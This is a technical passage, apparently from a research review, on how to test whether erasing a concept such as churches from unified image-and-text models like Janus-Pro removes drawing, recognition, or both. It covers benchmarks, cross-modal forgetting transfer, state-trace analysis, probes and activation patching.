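Here F is the score on forgotten concepts and K is the score on kept ones. For IDK, the specific loss is 85 points in the fill-in format and −9 points in multiple choice, where scores fell more on kept concepts than on forgotten ones. For LLMU, which trains the model to give unrelated answers, the fill-in score on forgotten concepts fell by 48 points, but the specific loss is only 7 points. LLMU seems to have damaged the model's ability to fill in blanks about anything. If an edited Janus-Pro got worse at naming churches, a researcher would need to do the same subtraction, with castles and lighthouses as the kept concepts, before calling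 the loss specific to churches.

RMU's score is far below chance. With four options, for example, a model that knew nothing about a landmark would still guess right 25% of the time. RMU trains the model so that forgotten concepts produce something close to a random pattern of activity at one layer, so the model may have stopped giving usable answers. But it scored this low on new photographs of forgotten concepts while still answering 84% of multiple-choice questions about kept ones, so some part of the model must still tell the two groups apart. A score far below chance is therefore poor evidence that the model no longer recognises a concept.

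Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the word "unlearning" for making a language model behave as if it had never seen certain training data. Such a model could still give some partly correct answers, so a score of zero is not the natural target. A fair comparison for a model with churches erased would be one that knew other buildings but had never learned about churches. It would still pick "church" from a list now and then, and it could describe the walls and the tower.

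### Text answers and other routes to the same knowledge

Chew and colleagues also asked about the forgotten concepts by name, with no image. After RMU, Qwen3-VL answered 83.91% of these multiple-choice questions correctly, down from 86.32%. They conclude that the model no longer recognises the concept in an image but retains its knowledge of it, and they call this removing an association. They say the whole concept has been removed when scores fall both with and without images.

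This distinction is useful, but some of the labels are doubtful. Plain gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the correct answers less likely, is labelled as removing whole concepts from Qwen3-VL. But the model's multiple-choice score on photographs fell by 21 points for concepts it was meant to forget and by 22 points for those it was meant to keep, which looks more like general damage than the removal of any concept.

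Other work looks for knowledge that a direct question would miss. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) describes a test of six vision-language models that separates recall of the facts used in training from indirect access to them. Yoon and colleagues list ways researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten text, including paraphrases, other languages and a little further training. The first two are easy to try on an edited image model. If it fails on "church" in English, the researcher can ask in French, or ask which religion the building belongs to.

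If a model writes out its reasoning, that reasoning can also be checked for the erased concept. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* that forgotten information can disappear from a model's final answer but remain in the reasoning before it. If an edited model writes "the steeple and the altar suggest a church" and then answers "a hall", the result should count as recognizing the concept but failing to report it.

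Li and colleagues also warn that a model may replace the forgotten answer with another one that the image doesn't support. Wrong answers are therefore worth sorting by type. *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* counts a caption as a hallucination only if it confidently names one specific animal other than the forgotten one. A similar rule for buildings would count "a castle" but not "an old stone building". The original model's errors provide the baseline. If it called 3% of churches castles and the edited model calls 40% of them castles, the edit has probably made the two harder for the model to tell apart. It also helps to count separately the answers that name the substitute used in the erasure training.

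Refusals need their own category, especially when nudity was the erased concept, because a model may decline to describe a picture that it recognises. In an experiment by Aerni and colleagues, a model with safety training on text alone could still generate unsafe images, so a refusal in text may reveal little about what the model has kept.

### New photographs and familiar concepts

Chew and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for testing models on the same examples used in the forgetting training. Their own benchmark has five training examples for every ten test examples. The models often seemed better at both forgetting the target concepts and keeping other knowledge on the training examples than on new ones. The gap was larger for questions with images than for text questions, probably because photographs of the same landmark differ in angle, background and style.

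Output-side erasure normally uses no photographs, so this kind of overfitting is less of a risk. The risk returns if the researcher tries to preserve understanding by including questions about photographs in the training, because the edited model might still name the churches in those photographs but fail on others. The test photographs should show different buildings from the training photographs, since a new picture of the same cathedral may be too similar.

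The choice of concept matters as well. Under the same training settings, the models forgot recently taught facts about invented people and landmarks much faster than they forgot real ones. Chew and colleagues give a theoretical reason. Erasing something that a model learned in a late round of training can be free, at least in principle, because the weights from before that round already lack it. For older knowledge, they derive a minimum cost to other concepts:

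$$\text{cost}\;\ge\;\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

Here γ is how far the score on the target concept has to fall, and K is the most that this score can change per unit of change in the weights, so the weights must move a distance of at least γ/K. Other concepts lose in proportion to the square of that distance, at a rate set by μ. They may also gain a little at first, at a rate of at most ε₀. The loss exceeds the gain if ε₀ is small enough.

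The result depends heavily on μ. Assuming that μ is positive means assuming that any sufficiently large change to the weights harms other concepts, which is most of what the bound is meant to show. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. The experiments still support the result, and they suggest that findings for an invented concept may not hold for churches. The likely harm to other concepts is another reason to test similar buildings, such as chapels, mosques and town halls.

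Training settings can also reverse a comparison. In one of Chew and colleagues' experiments, RMU clearly beat another method, KL Min, at a learning rate of 0.00001, but KL Min won by a wide margin at 0.00005. Anyone comparing how two erasure methods affect understanding should tune each separately, using only the drawing results.

### How much evidence "spared" needs

A study may find no significant drop in naming only because it used too few photographs. To claim that understanding survived, it is better to decide beforehand how large a loss would matter, then show that the actual loss is smaller. A limit of five percentage points might be reasonable when drawing has fallen from 96% to 5%.

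Testing both models on the same photographs makes this easier because only the changes count. Suppose the original model names 372 of 400 churches correctly and the edited model names 368. The edited model fails on 14 that the original got right and succeeds on 10 that the original got wrong. If n is the number of photographs, b the number of new failures and c the number of new successes, the loss and its standard error are

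$$\text{loss}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The loss is 1 point with a standard error of 1.2, which gives a 95% confidence interval from a gain of 1.4 points to a loss of 3.4. The whole interval is below the limit of five points, so the researcher can say that this edit spared naming on these photographs. If the test had used 40 photographs and found two new failures and one new success, the interval would run from a gain of 6 points to a loss of 11, which would not support that claim.

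Each test needs its own limit and its own result, because an average can hide a loss. An edited model may stay within five points of the original at naming churches but lose 20 points on unusual views. The interval also accounts only for variation from the choice of photographs, not for variation between runs of the same erasure.

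## Erasing recognition as well, and comparing the two erasures

Suppose an output-side erasure stops Janus-Pro from drawing churches, and concept-specific tests show that it still recognises them. Both abilities could still depend on one shared resource if drawing needs more of it than recognition does. To rule that out, a researcher needs an edit with the opposite effect, so they take another copy of the original model, remove its ability to recognise churches, and check whether it still draws them.

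### How to remove recognition

Most work on input-side erasure uses vision-language models that answer only in text. The survey *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025) lists several methods, including SIU, which removes visual recognition of a concept, and CLIPErase, which lowers a model's similarity scores for matching images and texts.

*Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* describes a method that trains only the vision encoder, in two stages. The first stage pairs photographs of the unwanted concept with false captions, so a picture of a dog gets a caption about a rabbit. In the second stage, the model writes several answers for each picture, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. An answer loses points for naming the dog and gains points for a correct broader term, such as "animal". For pictures of things the model should still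 recognise, an answer scores a point if it contains the right name. The paper reports forgetting and retention rates above 98%, on both everyday objects and faces.

The researchers chose to edit the encoder because editing the language layers may only teach a model to avoid a word. They turned the final-layer vectors of several edited models back into pictures, and the supposedly forgotten object was still visible after editing with most other methods.

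For the church question, though, the edit has to change weights that drawing also uses, such as the backbone of Janus-Pro or Liquid, or the BAGEL expert that reads text. Editing Janus-Pro's photograph encoder couldn't affect drawing, because the model doesn't use that encoder to draw from text.

The two erasures should be as alike as possible apart from the task they target. One way is to reverse EAR, the method that made a request for a church produce the same internal vectors as a request for an open field. The input-side version would use pairs of photographs, one with a church and one of the same scene without it:

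$$L_{\text{in}}=\sum_{k}\big\lVert h_k^{\text{edited}}(\text{church photo})-h_k^{\text{original}}(\text{substitute photo})\big\rVert^2$$

Here h_k is the vector that guides the k-th token of the answer. Both edits could then change the same five layers with the same kind of loss.

The test should also include text-only questions about churches, because erasing a model's ability to recognize a concept in images can also damage knowledge that doesn't depend on images. Chew and colleagues tested SCRUB, which trains a model to depart from its original answers about some concepts and keep them for others. On Qwen3-VL-8B, SCRUB cut multiple-choice accuracy on photographs of forgotten concepts from 88.8% to 3.1%, and accuracy on text-only questions fell from 86.3% to 41.2%. If a unified model stopped drawing churches after an edit like this, it might be because it no longer understood the word "church"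 in the request.

### Does forgetting transfer?

Several 2026 studies tested whether forgetting taught through text carries over to images, and the reverse. Most varied the input and kept text as the output, so they bear only indirectly on whether a model can lose recognition of a concept and still draw it.

In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose 250 targets, including people, landmarks and films, that their models recognized both by name and from a picture. They trained the models to forget facts about these targets, such as where Taylor Swift was born. Some training passages named the target, and others showed a picture and referred to "the person in the picture". The tests used both forms, with new pictures.

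The table gives the percentage of questions that Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly before and after training with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which makes the original answers less likely. NPO removed the most target knowledge of the four methods tested. The neighbours are related subjects that the model should still know. The last column is the drop in accuracy on the targets minus the drop on the neighbours.

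| Taught with | Tested with | Targets | Neighbours | Specific loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 85.1 → 49.8 | 82.3 → 67.4 | 20.4 points |
| Text | Images | 82.6 → 71.0 | 80.8 → 68.9 | −0.3 points |
| Images | Images | 82.6 → 45.2 | 80.8 → 66.1 | 22.7 points |
| Images | Text | 85.1 → 62.9 | 82.3 → 69.8 | 9.7 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that forgetting transfers better from images to text than from text to images. They found this with all four methods, and again in a 32-billion-parameter version of the model. The contrast is sharper for losses specific to the targets, because when training used text and the test used images, the neighbours lost as much as the targets, which may reflect only general damage. However, the questions were about facts, and a model that cannot give Taylor Swift's birthplace may still recognise her.

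In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) found the opposite asymmetry. They trained three older models, LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, to refuse harmful requests. After training on text, all three complied with fewer than 5% of requests presented as images. After training on images, InstructBLIP failed to refuse only about 3% of text requests, but LLaVA failed to refuse 40.3%, down from 73.6% before training. Many of LLaVA's answers were broken text, and a safety classifier judged only 13.9% of them harmful.

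The two studies differ too much to say which direction of transfer is generally easier, because one removed facts and the other taught refusals. Balaji and colleagues also tested transfer from text to images using pictures of written requests, so the models had to read the requests but did not need to recognise any object. They attribute the differences between their models to how each one combines images with text, which is a good reason to expect different results from Janus-Pro and BAGEL.

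Forgetting can also fail to transfer when the question is reversed. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* tests this with facts about invented people that the models could originally retrieve in both directions. After one forgetting method, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the right attribute for a person 4% of the time but could still identify the person from the attribute 60% of the time. Similarly, a model that can no longer name a concept could still be able to draw it, or the reverse.

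The fact-editing experiments by Gao and colleagues come closest to the church question because they tested images as well as text. The edits changed only the language layers, and the prompts for images did not mention the new fact. These are the results for PMET, an editing method that calculates the weight changes directly:

| Model | New fact in text | New fact in images | In images after written reasoning |
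|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 72.2% | 9.7% | 28.3% |
| BLIP3o-4B | 76.3% | 18.5% | 19.3% |
| OmniGen2 | 76.2% | 11.4% | 16.0% |

An input-side erasure in the language layers might likewise change a model's answers and leave its drawings mostly unchanged. But Gao and colleagues replaced facts rather than erasing recognition. An edit that makes a model draw blue apples has to overcome its strong tendency to draw red ones, whereas an erasure only has to disrupt drawing, which may be easier.

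In 100 cases, Gao and colleagues compared the vectors that the language layers produced for the same image prompt before and after an edit. The vectors changed by an average of 8% of their original size in Ovis-U1, 26% in OmniGen2 and 53% in BLIP3o-4B. Ovis-U1 then passes its vectors through a frozen layer, which Gao and colleagues think filters out much of the edit before it reaches the image generator. If a model with such a layer still drew churches after an input-side erasure, the filtering might be the reason, even if naming and drawing relied on the same knowledge. A researcher can check for this by measuring how much the erasure changes the vectors for "a church" on each side of the layer.

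### A design with both erasures

A full study would choose about 20 concepts that the original model both recognises and draws well. It would run both erasures several times on each concept, with different random seeds and training examples. Five runs of each would produce 200 edited models, which is feasible with fast methods, since Fan and colleagues trained their church edit for only 50 steps. The study would then run the same tests of understanding and generation on every model.

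The researcher should choose the settings for the input-side erasure without looking at any drawings. Many of the settings that Chew and colleagues tried on LLaVA-1.5 damaged the kept concepts as much as the forgotten ones. In a unified model, damage that broad would probably reduce both naming and drawing, which could be mistaken for evidence that they rely on the same knowledge of churches.

**Graded strength.** If the erasure is a LoRA correction BA added to the original weights W, one training run can supply several strengths:

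$$W_{\alpha}=W+\alpha BA,\qquad \alpha=0.25,\;0.5,\;0.75,\;1$$

A correction at half strength may not behave exactly like one from a shorter training run, so a few of these corrections are worth checking against copies saved during training.

As an undamaged control, the original model should take all the tests at least twice, with different random seeds. The difference between its scores shows how much variation comes from the tests.

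**Random changes.** Another control disturbs the same weights by the same amount without aiming at any concept. For each edited matrix, the researcher calculates the change ΔW and splits it into a set of strengths Σ and two sets of directions, P and Q. New random directions, R and S, then replace the old ones:

$$\Delta W=P\Sigma Q^{\top}\;\longrightarrow\;\Delta W_{\text{random}}=R\Sigma S^{\top}$$

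The random change matches the real erasure in overall size and in rank, which is the number of independent directions it affects. It may still do almost nothing, because random directions, unlike those found by training, usually don't matter. A larger version would therefore be a useful addition, scaled up until it impairs drawing as much as the real erasure did. If naming survives that too, the original dissociation may only show that drawing is easier to disrupt than naming.

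**Erasing something else.** Erasing boats should leave churches alone. The 20 concepts can serve as controls for one another, since every edited model can take the tests for all of them. If ℓ(j, i) is the loss on concept i after the erasure of concept j, and n is the number of concepts, then

$$\text{specific loss}_i=\ell(i,i)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\ell(j,i)$$

This compares scores on the same photographs and requests, so differences in difficulty between concepts cancel out. The average should leave out closely related concepts, because erasing "castle" might well lower the scores for "church" too.

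### Does one curve fit?

In *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, Dunn and Kirsner (1988) propose looking for a reversed association, which they define as any non-monotonic relation between two tasks. Kadlec and van Rooij explain in *Beyond Existence* that this requires two comparisons, one between conditions where both scores change in the same direction and another between conditions where they change in opposite directions.

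State-trace analysis checks for this pattern by plotting each condition as a point, with its understanding score on one axis and its generation score on the other. If both scores depend only on one resource, and more of it never lowers either score, then all the points must lie on a single curve that never falls, apart from noise.

These scores are invented:

| Condition | Understanding | Generation |
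|---|---|---|
| Intact | 92 | 90 |
| Output-side erasure | 89 | 8 |
| Input-side erasure | 12 | 85 |

The generation scores are 85, 8 and 90 in order of increasing understanding score, so no rising curve can fit them. The best compromise would make the two erasures equal on one of the tasks, for example by giving both a generation score of 46.5, which is 38.5 points from each of the real scores. If each score came from 400 independent trials, its standard error would be at most 2.5 points, so chance could hardly explain the misfit.

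The intact model scores highest on both naming and drawing, which rules out the possibility that whatever helps naming harms drawing. Scores from the two erasures alone would be consistent with that possibility, because they would fit a curve in which drawing falls as naming improves.

Now suppose the input-side erasure had produced 70 and 3 instead:

| Condition | Understanding | Generation |
|---|---|---|
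| Input-side erasure | 70 | 3 |
| Output-side erasure | 89 | 8 |
| Intact | 92 | 90 |

The drawing and naming columns now rise together. A single shared resource could explain these results if the intact model has the most of it, the input-side erasure leaves the least, and drawing collapses early as the resource shrinks while naming declines slowly. The input-side erasure lowered understanding more than the output-side erasure did, but it also lowered drawing slightly more, so it may simply have done more of the same damage.

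Varying the erasure strength can test that explanation. If a single curve relates understanding to generation, any strength of the input-side erasure that leaves understanding at 80 should leave generation between 3 and 8. If generation were 60 instead, the single-resource explanation would fail. Three points that fit a curve are therefore weak evidence for a shared resource. A good fit means little unless the two erasures cover overlapping ranges of scores.

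### Why an ordinary interaction is not enough

Researchers often test for a dissociation by looking for an interaction, meaning that an edit changes one score by more points than the other. In the invented example, the output-side erasure lowers understanding by 3 points and generation by 82, which is a large interaction. But because both scores fall, a single rising curve still passes exactly through the points for the intact and edited models.

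Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019) show how much this matters in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*. In one well-known experiment, people judged whether arguments were logically valid, with or without time pressure. Under pressure, validity affected their answers less and the believability of the conclusion affected them more, which psychologists took as evidence for two kinds of thinking. But on a state-trace plot, the four conditions lie very close to one rising curve. Stephens and colleagues reanalysed evidence from nine papers on reasoning and 28 on category learning, and many of the dissociations disappeared.

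Their statistical test finds the monotonic set of points that best fits the data, then simulates data from it to see how often chance would produce a fit as bad as the real one. A non-significant result doesn't prove there is only one resource, because a small study may miss a real departure from a monotonic curve.

*How to discover modules in mind and brain* (Henson, 2011) shows that a single module can produce even a crossover interaction between two experimental factors when there is only one measure. A reversed association across three conditions and two measures counts against a single module, provided each measure either always rises or always falls as the module's output increases. Here, the three conditions are the intact model and the two erasures.

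A curve should join only conditions for the same concept. A boat may be easier to name than a windmill but harder to draw, so joining their points could show a reversal before any edit. A change in how readily a model says yes can also create a false reversal. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, three versions of a forgetting method made Qwen3-VL-2B worse at retrieving facts about the forgotten people but more likely to confirm that two records belonged to the same person, with that rate rising from 42.5% to between 70% and 92.5%. The correct answer was always yes, and the rate also rose for people the model was meant to remember, so the model may only have become more willing to say yes.

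The processes behind a genuine reversed association need not be independent. Kadlec and van Rooij give an example with two processes, p and q, where q always equals −p². If one task depends on p and the other on p + q, the first score rises steadily with p, while the second rises until p reaches 0.5 and then falls. The two scores show a reversed association even though neither process can change without the other.

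### Testing the pattern across concepts

With many concepts, the researcher can calculate two differences for each concept c, after averaging its runs:

$$A_c=U_c^{\text{out}}-U_c^{\text{in}},\qquad B_c=G_c^{\text{in}}-G_c^{\text{out}}$$

U is understanding, G is generation, and the labels show which erasure the model received. A is positive if understanding is better after the output-side erasure than after the input-side one, and B is positive if generation is better after the input-side erasure. The ordinary interaction is A + B. The original invented scores give A = 77 and B = 77. The replacement scores give A = 19 and B = −5, so the interaction is still positive, at 14, even though one resource explains the results.

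A convincing double dissociation therefore needs both A and B to be clearly above zero. Suppose that across 20 concepts A averages 60 points with a standard deviation of 25, and B averages 12 with a standard deviation of 30. The 95% confidence intervals are about 48 to 72 for A and −2 to 26 for B. The interaction averages 72 points and would almost certainly be significant, but B's interval includes zero, so the study would not have shown that the input-side erasure impairs drawing less than the output-side erasure does.

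Averages can also create a pattern that no concept shows. If half the concepts have A = 40 and B = −10, and the other half have A = −10 and B = 40, both averages are 15. But one resource could explain the results for every concept, because for each concept one of the erasures did more harm to both tasks. The study should also report how many concepts have both differences clearly above zero.

### What each outcome allows

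An output-side erasure may also damage understanding, but comparing it with the input-side erasure can still be informative. Suppose the output-side erasure leaves understanding at 40 and generation at 8, while the input-side erasure leaves them at 12 and 85. No curve in which generation rises with understanding fits both of those points and the intact model. If the output-side erasure had left understanding at 5 instead, such a curve would fit, and the results could be explained by a single resource that naming requires more of than drawing does.

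In the table, "spared" means the loss is below a limit set in advance. Unless otherwise stated in a row, both edits change weights that the two tasks share, and the control conditions show no similar loss.

| After output-side erasure | After input-side erasure | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing lost, naming spared | Not tested | The edit removed drawing and spared naming. One shared resource could explain this. |
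| Drawing lost, naming spared | Naming lost, drawing spared | No single shared resource explains both results. |
| Drawing lost, naming spared | Naming lost, drawing at least as bad as after the output-side erasure | Naming can survive an edit that abolishes drawing. One shared resource could explain everything. |
| Drawing lost, naming damaged | Not tested | Erasing the drawing of this concept also impaired recognition of it. |
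| Drawing lost, naming damaged | Naming lost, drawing spared | Drawing can survive an edit that abolishes naming. One shared resource is ruled out only if naming is clearly worse after the input-side erasure. |
| Both lost | Both lost | Each edit harmed both tasks. They may share a part, or each edit may have damaged separate parts. |
| Drawing lost, naming spared, with the same pattern after random changes | Any result | Drawing is more fragile than naming under this kind of disturbance. |
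| Both damaged, with the same losses after erasing unrelated concepts | Any result | The training caused general damage. The result shows nothing specific about this concept. |
| Naming spared, but it uses none of the edited weights | Any result | The output-side erasure left the weights for naming unchanged, so this result was certain in advance. |

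## What kind of separation a result shows

Suppose an edited Janus-Pro names churches as well as it did before the edit but no longer draws them. At least four things could have happened inside the model, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

### Four explanations

The edit may have broken the link from the word "church" to the image output, so that a request no longer activates the model's knowledge of churches. Or a request may still produce the usual internal activity, which the edit now blocks near the output. In both cases the knowledge is still in the model. Alternatively, the model may have had separate stores of knowledge for drawing and recognising churches, and the edit may have destroyed the one for drawing. Finally, the result may be the resource artefact, in which both tasks share a single store that is now too degraded for drawing but still good enough for recognition.

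| Explanation | Retraining to draw churches | Completing part of a church picture | Related buildings | Internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken link | Fast | Works if the prompt omits the word | Mostly spared | Changed for requests that say "church", unchanged for photographs |
| Late block | Fast | Fails if the block acts whatever the prompt | Spared unless they need the blocked features | Normal until the block, then suppressed |
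| Separate stores | About as slow as for an unfamiliar building | Fails | May be harder to draw, but not to name | Changed during drawing, unchanged for photographs |
| Degraded shared store | Faster than for an unfamiliar building | Produces a vague or generic building | Harder to draw, and harder to name in difficult photographs | Churches and castles less distinct in both tasks |

These explanations can overlap. A broken link or a late block describes where the edit acted, while the other two also describe how the model stored its knowledge. If the edit only broke the link, the result doesn't show whether drawing and recognition use the same stored knowledge, so it matters whether an erasure works by avoidance or by destruction.

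Surviving recognition might itself help the model relearn drawing, which complicates the retraining prediction. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* offers some evidence against this for simple concepts. When the researchers left a colour or shape out of either the drawing data or the captions and questions, the model could not use it at all in the task that lacked it. They then trained the models on the missing concept for 2,000 steps. Models that could already answer questions about a colour learned to draw it no faster than models that had never been trained on it, and for shapes they were only slightly faster. Models that had already learned to draw a colour or shape did learn to answer questions about it faster, with average accuracy during training 13 to 27 points higher.

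So if an edited model quickly relearns to draw churches, it probably kept some of what it used for drawing. But churches may differ from colours. In the same experiments, spatial relations, sizes and numbers that the models had learned only from captions and questions did partly carry over to drawing.

### Hiding and deleting in a small network

*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studies a network small enough to distinguish a late block on output from damage to the stored features. The network compresses 16 features into four numbers, then reconstructs the features from those numbers. In the main experiment, features A and B lie in opposite directions on one axis, so erasing that axis removes both. The researchers trained the network to stop outputting B.

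They first kept the compressing part fixed, which guaranteed that B would remain inside the network. Restoring a single number, the bias of B's output, then brought back much of the network's ability to detect B. AUROC, the probability that an input containing B scores higher than one without it, rose from 0.505, about chance, to 0.815. When they let the compressing part train as fast as the rest, restoring the bias did not help (AUROC 0.501), and B's contribution to the four numbers had shrunk from 0.2 to 0.002.

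The output could rise without recovery. Replacing B's suppressed score with its absolute value raised the output, but it rose more for inputs that contained only A, and AUROC fell to 0.159. For the same reason, a test of whether a model can recover churches should also request other buildings, in case the model now draws churches for everything. Recovery could also fail for reasons other than deletion. With an extra trainable layer, restoring the bias gave an AUROC of only 0.538, and also restoring B's output weights raised it to 0.688.

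In Janus-Pro, a researcher could restore late components of the original model one at a time, starting with the image head, and ask for a church after each step. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a comparable design for language models. However, restoring a component also restores any knowledge it contained. If churches return after the researcher restores ten layers, the modified layers may have been blocking generation, or the original layers may have brought back knowledge the model had lost.

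### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. To look for churches, a researcher records the vector h at one layer for many pictures of churches and other buildings, then fits weights w and a constant b so that

$$P(\text{church}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

is high for churches and low for the rest. The researcher can repeat this at every layer and test each probe on new pictures. If a late block explains the edit, a probe should detect a church in the middle layers while the model responds to a request for one. If the shared store is degraded, probes should also find it harder to tell churches from castles in photographs.

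When a prompt asks for a drawing of a church, a probe can succeed just by detecting the word "church". It is better to read the vectors at the image positions and to include some requests that describe a church without naming it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a related check, in which researchers give words random labels and test whether a probe can learn those too. If it can, its success on the real labels may only reflect memorisation.

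The main limit of probing is that a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision model to count up to ten black shapes. In the final layers, a probe could read the total from the vector for a single object with more than 90% accuracy, but replacing that vector with one from a picture with a different total did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on the object vectors, but replacing one could change the answer.

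The same problem arises in unified models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that probes using Chameleon's full vectors succeeded at every layer, so the probe results did not show which layers affected the model's behaviour. The paper also found decodable information in certain layers of BAGEL's understanding pathway, but changing the vectors along a single direction had no causal effect.

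A stronger test, called amnesic probing, removes the information the probe found and checks whether performance drops. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), earlier work with this method found that a probe's accuracy need not reflect how much the information matters to the task. For the edited Janus-Pro, a researcher could remove the probe's church direction while the model processes photographs. If the model gets worse at naming churches but not castles, it was probably using that information.

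A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the information may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot read. In the small network, more flexible predictors could still detect traces of B after training had weakened it.

### Copying activity from the intact model

Activation patching tests use more directly. The researcher gives the intact and edited models the same request, then replaces some of the edited model's vectors with the intact model's:

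$$h^{\text{edited}}_{\ell,p}\;\leftarrow\;h^{\text{intact}}_{\ell,p}$$

ℓ is the layer and p is the token's position. The edited model then continues from the copied vectors. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes this kind of copying between two models as a way to find where information starts to affect behaviour. If copying only the vector for the word "church" makes the edited model generate churches again, a broken link becomes a good explanation. If churches return only when the researcher copies vectors at the image positions near the output, a late block is more likely.

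If an edit changes only the first five layers, copying every vector that leaves the fifth layer of the intact model into the edited one, for the prompt and for each new image token, is guaranteed to reproduce the intact model's output. An informative test therefore has to copy vectors at only some positions. It should also try the vector for "castle", to check that the effect is specific to churches.

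Even a specific effect can be ambiguous. *TULIP* (2026) warns that if the receiving model already knows a fact, its later layers may supply the fact themselves, with the copied vector serving only as a cue. In the church test, even a cue would be useful to find, since it would mean the edited model kept some of what it needs for drawing. But the result wouldn't show that the copied vectors carried the details of the church, because the intact model may have supplied most of them. *TULIP* avoids this problem by copying into a model that never learned the fact. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) also uses a model trained without the forgotten data as its standard. A unified model that never learned about churches would be an excellent control, but someone would have to train one.

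A newer method, from *The Elephant in the Question* (Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro, 2026), turns a text vector into a picture. It takes the vector for a word, adjusts its centre and scale, and puts it in place of "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing". The model's own image generator then draws it. In a question about which continent the biggest land animal lives on, the vector for "animal" produced a picture of an elephant, although neither the question nor the answer named one. The method worked on six unified models, including Janus-Pro, Liquid and BAGEL.

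An edited model may be unable to draw a church from any vector, so the researcher should insert its vectors into the intact model. Suppose the edited model answers a question about christenings, and the intact model draws a church from one of the vectors behind that answer. The edited model evidently still produces something that the intact model can draw as a church, but a weak trace of the concept may be enough for that. Failure would be even less informative because, as Braun and colleagues caution, a vector may contain information that the generator does not show. On their test questions, the method revealed the unnamed object only a third of the time on average across three models.

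They also found evidence that such vectors affect text answers. After training Show-o2 with pictures, they copied the trained vectors for a story's subject into the original model, which then answered 47 to 49 of 56 questions correctly, up from 41. This shows that the copied vectors accounted for part of the improvement, but it doesn't show which information in them was responsible.

### Comparing representations

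A researcher can also measure how much the edit changed the model's internal vectors overall. A common measure is linear CKA (centred kernel alignment). Let each row of X hold the intact model's vector for one picture and the same row of Y hold the edited model's, with the average subtracted from every column. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

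where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score is 1 if the pictures have the same pattern of similarities in both models, and lower if the patterns differ. A broken link should leave it near 1 for photographs of churches, whereas a degraded shared store should lower it.

The score can miss the loss of one concept because it mostly reflects differences among all the other pictures. Using only pictures of churches and similar buildings helps. The score also stays at 1 if the edit rotates every vector in the same way, even though later layers may no longer be able to use them. A lower score may reflect a change that doesn't affect the model's ability to name what is in a picture.

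Comparing drawing with recognition in the intact model also shows how they differed before the edit. Ru and colleagues found that the drawing representation often encoded small changes that the understanding representation did not. Giving the understanding pathway access to the drawing representation improved its average score by 3.6 to 6.0 points over ordinary training on the same data. The models therefore contained useful visual detail that they did not normally use to answer questions.

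### What happens when one model learns both tasks

If drawing and recognition share resources, learning one might affect the other. The benchmark *UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, March 2026) compared unified models with vision-language models that do not draw, using 3,000 questions on subjects such as geometry, puzzles and visual illusions. When the models answered directly, without drawing anything first, 13 of 17 unified models scored lower than the model they were paired with. The other four, BAGEL, Janus-Pro, AIA and MMaDA, scored higher. Two of the 13 have identical scores in every category, which is probably a copying error.

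Wen and colleagues attribute the losses to interference between the two training goals. They reject forgetting as the cause because the unified models also trained on large amounts of understanding data, but that data may have been worse or less relevant than the original, so forgetting remains possible. Some pairs also differed in more than the ability to draw. When a unified model was not built directly from a vision-language model, the researchers compared it with the closest one available, so BAGEL's gain of 2.5 points over LLaVA-OneVision may come from better training data.

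Unified models built on the same base model had similar patterns of gains and losses. Part of that similarity is automatic, because each gain or loss is a model's score minus the score of the shared base model. If the base model happened to do badly on mazes, every model built on it would seem to have improved on mazes.

*Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (September 2026) provides a better-controlled comparison. The researchers started from one language model and trained it on understanding, drawing or both, using several arrangements of weights. In the table, "one task" combines the results of two specialised models.

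| Weights | Trained on | Reading text in images | Visual and spatial questions | Following drawing prompts | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shared | One task | 71.96 | 60.72 | 51.16 | 7.05 |
| All shared | Both | 72.12 | 61.77 | 51.03 | 5.92 |
| Separate for text and images | One task | 66.84 | 59.54 | 57.55 | 7.72 |
| Separate for text and images | Both | 62.11 | 57.49 | 63.47 | 7.97 |
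| Separate for drawing | Both | 72.09 | 62.38 | 63.96 | 7.90 |

When the tasks shared all the weights, training on both slightly improved understanding but reduced image quality. When all image tokens had their own weights, drawing improved but understanding got worse. Giving only the drawing tokens separate weights, much as BAGEL does, largely avoided both losses. Which ability suffers therefore depends on the architecture, so an erasure result from Janus-Pro may not hold for BAGEL.

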